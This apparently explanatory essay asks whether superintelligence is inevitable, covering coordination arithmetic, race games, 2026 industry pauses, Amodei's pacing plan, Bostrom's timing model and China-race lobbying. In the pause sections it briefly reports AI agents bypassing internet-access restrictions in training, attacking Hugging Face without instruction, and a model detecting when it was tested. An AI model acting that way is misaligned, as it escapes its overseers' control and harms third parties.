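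Human cloning is a better precedent for lasting restraint. Grace notes that countries barely pursue cloning or the genetic alteration of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, he went to prison. But the rewards of cloning are small and slow, since a cloned child takes twenty years to grow up, and a government that abstains does not fear that its rival will gain a decisive military lead next year. Many people also find cloning repellent in itself, whereas they use and like AI products that come from the same research as superintelligence.

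Borretti prefers nuclear examples, noting that most states that could have built nuclear weapons did not, and that rich countries gave up much of the nuclear power they could have had. His claim that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere" is wrong, since about thirty countries run reactors, though regulation has certainly made it slower to build and more expensive. Nuclear weapons are a worse comparison for preventing superintelligence altogether. States agreed to limit their spread only after the first nuclear powers had raced to build them, and those powers kept theirs. Limiting the number of owners would not be enough if a single superintelligence could escape control.

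Grace's list is also biased, because it includes technologies that people succeeded in slowing but omits those they tried and failed to slow. And some of the restraint it describes looks like a mistake. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her examples are good evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology, but not that they should.

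### The arithmetic of holding back

If five developers could build superintelligence and each one independently holds back with probability 0.8, the probability that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. With twenty developers it is 0.8^20, or about 0.01. These figures are invented, but they show why the inevitability claim is persuasive, since at least one developer will probably go ahead even if each one, taken alone, probably won't.

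Any one company can break a halt, but no single company can do much to bring one about. If one of the five keeps a promise never to build, the probability that nobody builds rises only from 0.33 to 0.8^4, or 0.41.

A shared rule changes this calculation because the companies no longer decide separately. If a law with inspections raised each developer's probability of holding back to 0.98, the probability that all of them held back would be 0.90 for five developers and 0.67 for twenty. A control on chips could have a larger effect. If every developer needed chips licensed by one government, and that government refused with probability 0.8, the probability of a halt would be 0.8 however many developers there were. Companies could also make a rule for themselves. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together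 when a model fails.

It may therefore be possible to stop the building of superintelligence even if no single firm can do so alone. But the example assumes that a government would pass such a rule or that rivals would agree on one, which is the hardest part. It also treats the companies' decisions as independent, when they watch each other closely.

### When does it pay to race?

Grace used simple two-player games to show how much the best choice depends on the danger. In her arms race game, each player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. A player who builds alone therefore gains 9, and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, nothing changes. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does.

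Now suppose that if either player builds superintelligence, everything is destroyed. Both players then lose 10 units, and a builder loses 1 more for the cost of building. A player who builds loses 11, while a player who abstains loses 10 if the other builds and nothing otherwise, so no sensible player builds, even if the other one does.

Grace's third game lies between these two, with a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. On average, a player who builds alone loses 1, one who builds alongside the other loses 6, and one who abstains while the other builds loses 10. Each player does best by copying the other, so neither builds if both expect restraint, and both build if both expect a race.

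With Grace's payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and abstaining is always better if it is above 90%. In between, the best choice is to do what the other player does. She warns that she made up the payoffs. Human extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of a research programme, and a heavier loss would lower the 45% threshold. The 90% threshold would stay the same, because abstaining does nothing to prevent destruction once the other player builds. She argues that the existence of a rival does not by itself make racing sensible.

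Real players also disagree about the danger. A company that puts the risk at 5% will build regardless of what the others do. Once it does, a company that puts the risk at 50% does better, on these figures, to build too. One optimistic company can therefore start a race among others that would all have preferred to abstain, so persuading that company, or restraining it by law, may matter more than persuading the rest.

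### How belief can make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", illustrated it with a bank run. Customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this to AI, arguing that the outcome depends partly on how people interpret the technology and act on that interpretation.

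In Grace's third game, rational players can end up building because each believes the other will. If the chance of destruction is 50%, building is the better choice for any player who thinks the other is more than 20% likely to build. A player who keeps hearing that the other side will never stop will easily pass that threshold. The other side then sees a competitor building and draws the same conclusion.

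Investors who expect superintelligence put money into the companies most likely to build it. The companies spend the money on chips and researchers, and their models improve, which attracts more investors. Investors can profit without believing in superintelligence if others later pay more for their shares.

The belief that superintelligence is coming anyway also affects hiring, because it gives engineers a reason to join the most careful company building it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of its responsible practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy the practices. Recruiting this way may well improve safety, but it also gives a frontier developer more good engineers. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*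 that Anthropic's race to lead on safety induces others to race to superintelligence as well.

Borretti sees the same thing among AI safety organisations. If they take superintelligence as given, they look for ways to make it go well and never consider preventing it, even if it can't be made to go well.

But a bank run needs only frightened customers, whereas superintelligence also needs the technology to work. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build it and that enlarging current models will not be nearly enough. The rapid progress of those models in 2026 makes him look overconfident, but he is right that money and belief cannot guarantee a scientific result. Belief can also provoke resistance. Jedlička criticises forecasts of catastrophe that leave out meaningful opposition, because people who expect a disaster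 often organise to prevent it.

### "Never" and "not yet"

The word "inevitable" sets no time limit, and as Borretti notes, almost anything will happen if you wait long enough. He suggests "n-inevitable" instead, where *n* is a number of years. Calling superintelligence 10-inevitable means that it will arrive within ten years whatever people decide, a much stronger claim than that it will arrive eventually. Without the number, a speaker can go from "machines will surpass us within a million years" to "we should build them today". Borretti compares this to saying that since he is going to die someday, it might as well be today.

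Grace describes a related habit, among people who worry about AI, of treating a delay that can't last forever as if it would last no time at all.

A prohibition has to bind everyone who could ever build superintelligence, for as long as it remains dangerous, while a delay only has to bind the companies near the front and can end before the others catch up. In the earlier example, if each of the five developers decides again every year whether to hold back, the probability that all five do so is 0.33 for one year and 0.8^15, or 0.04, for three years.

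A delay is useful only if people do something with the time. Amodei argued in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He wrote that researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Some people in AI safety think instead that faster progress now would be safer because it would make later progress smoother, a view Grace reports without endorsing. A pause in training while chip factories keep running could end in a sudden jump in capabilities, which is a reason to slow gradually or to control chips as well.

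### The employees' letter and OpenAI's pauses

The events of 2026 are the best available test of whether AI companies can choose their pace. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not demand a slowdown in the letter. The distinction mattered because, according to Fortune, a slowdown requires a way to check that it is happening, and every company has to follow the same rules at the same time.

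The signatories work for the companies that supposedly cannot stop, and they evidently thought governments could change the pace. But they asked governments to act and did not expect their employers to act alone.

In August OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Rodriguez reports that OpenAI had found the model extremely good at hacking and used the pause to tighten security and run more tests. The Indian Express wrote in mid-September that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates its restart to 28 August.

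OpenAI then released Astra, at first to a limited set of users. According to Rodriguez, outside testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and had told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe. She calls the pause expensive and admirable, but OpenAI itself decided when to end it.

A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI evidently could stop when it wanted to, and in both cases it decided when the danger justified stopping and what would justify starting again.

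### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

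Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei wanted the democracies to keep their lead over China throughout.

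Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. A day later he added that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

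Agreeing committed Altman, Musk and Hassabis to little. Altman made a specific promise on evaluators, but none of the three named a date, a limit or a training run that they would give up. Zuckerberg's reply also counts, in its way, against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, since he claimed that companies can hold a model back when they see a reason to.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raised two serious objections to the plan. It argued that costly rules would protect large companies like Anthropic from smaller rivals, and it questioned whether METR was independent, since part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The small number of companies makes it possible for them to coordinate, but also makes their coordination look like a cartel.

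The other objection is that compliance would be hard to check. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which nobody could detect from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit was the arms agreements that capped missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, which is a good reason to begin with them, but it is hard to imagine China admitting American evaluators or the United States admitting Chinese ones.

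Governments showed little enthusiasm for the plan. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". But the White House later signed a voluntary accord with leading companies. Amodei noted that the accord advocated steps similar to his evaluators.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve its successors, and that since mid-October six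 METR researchers have had access to new Claude models similar to that of employees.

Amodei wanted Congress to go further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposals, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. Regulators could extend the wait and could block training or release if a model's abilities advanced faster than its safety. He preferred such thresholds to a cap on computing power but gave no values for them. He argued that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that breaks the rules could endanger the public.

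Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to require. Amodei called Anthropic's measures experiments and did not permanently commit to any of them. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right, but a company could lose six weeks to an ordinary engineering problem. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will not necessarily punish a company for a short delay.

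The other companies did not stop. Google kept releasing models that autumn, and Punto Informatico observes that Anthropic itself had announced ever more powerful ones after Amodei's September essay. By early December, individual companies had shown that they could delay training for weeks at a time, at some cost and for reasons they chose, but the industry as a whole had not halted and nothing bound a company to stay stopped. In the terms of the arithmetic above, several developers had held back at different times, but not all of them at once.

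Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that in December Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Punto Informatico writes that a law on frontier AI may have a better chance in the new Congress, where the Democrats have a majority, but that Trump can still veto it.

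## What benefits are promised, and do they justify speed?

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. About seven million people die worldwide every six weeks, and anyone who thinks superintelligence would have saved most of them will want a good reason for any delay. Developers and investors use this reasoning to argue for building quickly. The strength of their argument depends on what superintelligence would deliver and to whom, and on how much a delay would improve safety.

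### Amodei's forecasts for medicine

Amodei gave the most detailed promises in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guessed that once powerful AI exists, it could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he was describing what might happen "if everything goes right".

Amodei guesses that a large number of very capable AI researchers would speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also often come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI researchers could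 pursue them in parallel.

He is very sceptical that they could fit a century of progress into a single year, because cells and animals grow at a fixed speed and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Better reasoning also cannot replace missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He expects clinical trials to slow progress less than they do now. Trials take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect their effects. By contrast, regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked well, in nine months.

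On this basis he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. He concedes that his list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. For example, he supports the cancer figure by noting that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. A hundred years at that rate would cut them by 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years, so the figure requires AI to deliver more than a century of ordinary progress in a decade.

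Amodei is much less confident about poverty and politics. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He calls growth of 20% a year in developing countries a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours peace or democracy.

### Altman and Andreessen on abundance

Altman's promise is broader and supported by less evidence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that shortages of intelligence and energy have long limited human progress, and that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With good governance, he wrote, people could then "theoretically have anything else". He expects robots to build more robots, chip factories and data centres, until the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of the electricity it uses. He wrote that an average ChatGPT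 query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for almost 20,000 queries.

He called intelligence "too cheap to meter" well within reach. Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the same phrase about electricity in 1954, but households still pay for it by the meter. Very cheap intelligence would make software and some research cheaper, but houses, land and a nurse's time would stay expensive unless the robots also arrived.

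Altman wanted developers to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it too much in any person, company or country. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would be getting rich so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before. If alignment comes first, the benefits cannot justify going faster than alignment research allows. Altman did not say what developers should do if they can build superintelligence before they have solved alignment.

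In *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman wrote that the upside of AI is so great that "we owe it to ourselves, and the future" to work out how to navigate the risks (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Marc Andreessen instead described a duty to hurry. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he promised every child an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, and called developing and spreading AI a moral obligation. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, later that year, he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, a line that Pérez-Urbina uses to introduce the doctrine he studies. He also wrote that slowing AI will cost lives, and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

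By Andreessen's standard, a regulator who asks for one more trial of a drug has committed murder if the drug works and saved lives if it is poisonous, and nobody can know which until the trial is over. But he is right that delay has victims, and that people notice them less than they would notice the victims of a disaster. The sensible response is to estimate how many victims each would have.

### The price of a year

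About 60 million people die each year out of about 8.2 billion, or 0.73%. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. But if building superintelligence also carries some chance of killing everyone, each percentage point cut from that chance saves 82 million lives on average. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.73 percentage points. If it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save a net 22 million lives on average.

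A six-week delay to the whole field would be worth having if it cut the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point. Amodei, who firmly believes in the abundance, argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right and the risk is more than a few per cent, that delay is worth having even on these generous terms. But somebody who puts the whole risk at 0.5% can never justify a year's delay in this way, because the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.73 points. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is, and the promised cures do little to settle that.

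The calculation leaves out several things, some of which would raise the break-even figure and others lower it. One is how many more years people would live. Most people who die in a given year are old. If superintelligence gave each of them ten more years, and the average person alive today has forty left, the break-even figure would fall to about 0.18 points. If it gave everybody many centuries of healthy life, their current age would hardly matter and the figure would return to about 0.7.

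Future people make a bigger difference, because extinction would prevent them from living. Counting just ten future generations of today's size brings the break-even figure below 0.07 points. But billions of people who survive the year of delay would spend it sicker or poorer than necessary. If that loss were worth 1% of a life to each of them, it would add one point to the break-even figure.

Finally, a delay may postpone the benefits without making people safer. This happens if one company stops and its rivals carry on, or if everybody stops and nobody does any safety research.

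### Bostrom's model

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the dangers of AI, has made the most careful version of the argument from delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone will die without it too, 170,000 people a day. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

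In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence would produce medicine good enough to hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

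That holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also compares launching now with never launching, but few of the people who want more time are asking that superintelligence never be launched.

Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk if developers launched today, *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, *m₀* the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m₁* the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that gives people now alive the most years is

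t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the answer comes out below zero, the best choice is to launch at once. Putting some numbers into the formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

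Each reduction is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 20% risk that falls by 10% in a year becomes 18%. Long waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The constant death rate of 1/40 is a problem, though, because it means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. That is about 205 million deaths, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive are fairly young and their deaths come later. Replacing 2.5% with today's 0.73% in the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to more than eleven years. The longer figure overstates the case for waiting, because today's population will die at a rising rate as it ages. The right answer for that case lies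 somewhere between eight months and eleven years, a range too wide to support a claim that delays should be short.

Bostrom tried several refinements. Giving each future year 3% less weight than the one before generally lengthens the wait. So does accounting for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The wait shortens if he assumes that life would be much better after superintelligence.

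Bostrom's most useful refinement concerns when to wait. He thinks safety researchers will learn fastest in the first weeks and months after they have the finished system, because they can then test it and use its abilities to help. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that people can keep a finished superintelligence contained while they study it. That assumption needs defending, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, before anyone had deployed them for that purpose. The plan also needs a developer with time to spare, and Bostrom estimates the leader's advantage at a small number of months.

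Readers have taken Bostrom's paper as more of a call to action than it is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed it up as "we should go for it" in the headline of his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. He added that a pause near the end might make sense, though he also thought pausing risky (Clark, 2026). In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that he finds accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and counted the paper as an example of it. Bostrom asked readers of his forum post not to fixate on the numbers, and he says in the paper that the models do not by themselves support any policy.

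The strongest reason for caution about the paper is that it counts only people now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his own 2003 argument that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. Counting them does not justify waiting for ever, because a world without superintelligence also faces risks, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed those background risks against the risk of launching and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. If the background risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year improved the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.1 percentage points, which is much less than 0.73 points. Binder also found that people who care only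 about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity should, which is worrying if a few company heads make the decision.

### Who would get the benefits?

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worst off would then be a reason to hurry, but only if they receive the benefits. If superintelligence kills everyone, all of the poor die, whereas its cures may reach only some of them. Anyone the cures never reach bears the full danger of an early launch and loses nothing by a delay. If the cures reached only half of the people who would otherwise die, the break-even figure for a year's delay would fall from 0.73 points to 0.37.

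Andreessen answered that companies make the most money by selling to the largest possible market. He gave the example of Tesla, which sold expensive cars first and used the proceeds to build cheaper ones. Amodei gives a similar answer for rich countries, where he expects markets to lower prices and voters to demand access to lifesaving treatments. He notes that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities. But he also says that many existing health measures still have not reached everyone, and that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest.

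Phones are good evidence that people will get cheap things they can buy, but weaker evidence about income. If AI takes over paid work, the people who did it may have less to spend, even if goods are cheap. Amodei treats inequality of wealth as a separate problem from access to medicine, and a harder one. Fast Company Middle East objected to Altman's *The Intelligence Age* on similar grounds, arguing that AI seems more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few with the resources and skills to apply it. Altman's main remedy in that essay was more computing power, which would make AI cheaper to use but would not settle who owns it.

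None of this shows that slower development would be fairer. A delay would help share the benefits only if governments used it to introduce tax laws, health programmes or ownership rules that would otherwise come too late. Barkett points out that the sick and the poor appear in these essays as beneficiaries but did not help write them, so any such rules would have to come from outside the companies.

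### Could narrower AI do much of it?

Many signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* oppose superintelligence but want AI for medicine. They can point to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If specialised tools like this can deliver most of the promised cures, people could have them without the risk of building superintelligence.

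Amodei admires AlphaFold, but he forecasts a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He thinks people who picture AI as a tool for analysing data have misunderstood him, because he expects the acceleration to come from speeding up the whole research process. He may well be right that specialised tools would be slower. But a system that can do everything a biologist does can probably do a great deal else, so the benefits he forecasts are hard to separate from the dangers.

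Bostrom accepts that progress with weaker AI would change his conclusion. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without it. People would then be less likely to die during those 50 years than they now are in ten. So anyone who wants to delay superintelligence has a good reason to fund medical research, including medical AI.

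He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. That is a fair point, but it also applies to a superintelligence's treatments, and in his models the death rate drops to that of a 20-year-old at the moment of launch. He could reply, with Amodei, that a superintelligence's treatments would work so well that short trials would be enough, but nobody has yet shown how much this would reduce the delay.

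### Are the gains arriving?

In June 2025 Altman wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive. He named no scientists and gave no measure of productivity. OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for each day its researchers do also comes from the company itself.

Independent measurements from 2026 show AI use and coding activity growing faster than results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The profits may come later, since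 firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology.

The software result fits Amodei's point that other things limit progress when intelligence is plentiful. If AI does half of a project ten times as fast and people do the other half at the old speed, the project still takes 55% of the original time. Programmers also have to decide what is worth building, and users have to want it.

Scientific results are harder to count, and some are disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something useful, but a discovery made with access to four years of other people's work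 is poor evidence for a tenfold acceleration.

AI has a stronger record in mathematics. Clark reported in February that AI systems had solved frontier proofs, and in October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026). Mathematics needs no cell cultures, patients or regulators, so AI can advance it with almost none of the delays that Amodei lists for biology. Rapid progress on proofs is therefore weak evidence about how soon the cures will come.

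Amodei's 5-to-10-year forecast starts only when powerful AI exists, so a shortage of cures in 2026 would not refute it. The forecast would be in doubt if, ten years after powerful AI arrives, cancer deaths were still falling by only 2% a year.

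## How is the race with China used in lobbying and election campaigns?

The promise of abundance gives Americans little reason to insist on building superintelligence first, because people would welcome a cure for cancer from any country. The claim that the United States is in a race with China provides that reason. Since 2017, American companies, investors and officials have cited the race when asking for research money, military contracts and lighter regulation. They have also cited it both to seek limits on chip exports and to oppose them.

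### From China's 2017 plan to the Pentagon

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a "New Generation AI Development Plan" that aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race.

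In the same year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". China had published a plan to lead in AI, but Altman's claim of a crash programme to build AGI went much further.

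Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if American law held back technologies such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind them. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing also prepared him to answer proposals to break up Facebook by saying this would strengthen Chinese companies. Chinese competition was real but had no bearing on what Facebook had done with its users' data. Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government and had jogged around Tiananmen Square as a publicity stunt.

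Defence contractors made a similar case for military spending. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Between 2021 and 2024 the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Lobbying may have helped, but Pentagon leaders already supported military use of AI. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI.

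### Chip controls and the fear of coming second

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory panel, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Technology companies stood to gain from most of these measures, but the export controls would cost American equipment makers sales.

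The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the people who prepared the controls had come from research organisations, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford and worked for the commission. After ChatGPT's release, three ideas became popular among US policymakers: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas made the race seem far more urgent than it had in 2017, when China's stated goal was thirteen years away and concerned AI in general.

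Leopold Aschenbrenner took this reasoning furthest in *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He therefore profits if governments and companies take his advice. These investments are weak evidence about his sincerity, because he would have reason to buy the same shares whether he believed AGI was near or only wanted others to believe it.

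### Wang's advertisement and OpenAI's submission

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A QR code linked to a letter in which he set out a five-point plan for winning and warned that China's abilities were growing quickly and that the United States might fall behind. Wang later moved to Meta, and in November 2026 he wrote that the path to superintelligence was not inevitable. The two statements are compatible, since a race can be both real and avoidable, but in 2025 he was urging the president to speed up.

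Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said R1 showed that Trump was right to cancel the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies and Biden had not asked whether China would do the same. The administration also ordered an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and asked the public for suggestions.

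In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". By Transformer's count, the company mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal. The government had asked how to keep the United States dominant, so the count alone proves little. But some of the proposals depend on the race much more than others. More data centres would plausibly help the United States stay ahead. OpenAI also wanted fewer copyright restrictions on training data. It could argue that Chinese developers would otherwise train on books and articles that American ones cannot use, but the change would save it money on licences even if there were no race.

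Other companies used the same argument in their submissions. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported maintaining American dominance and warned that developers might have to move overseas if the United States did not supply enough energy. It also asked the government to develop the ability to assess powerful AI systems quickly, which would bring Anthropic itself more scrutiny. Abiri groups all these submissions as examples of industry adopting the language of national security, but companies that cite China to avoid oversight are using the argument differently from those that ask for more.

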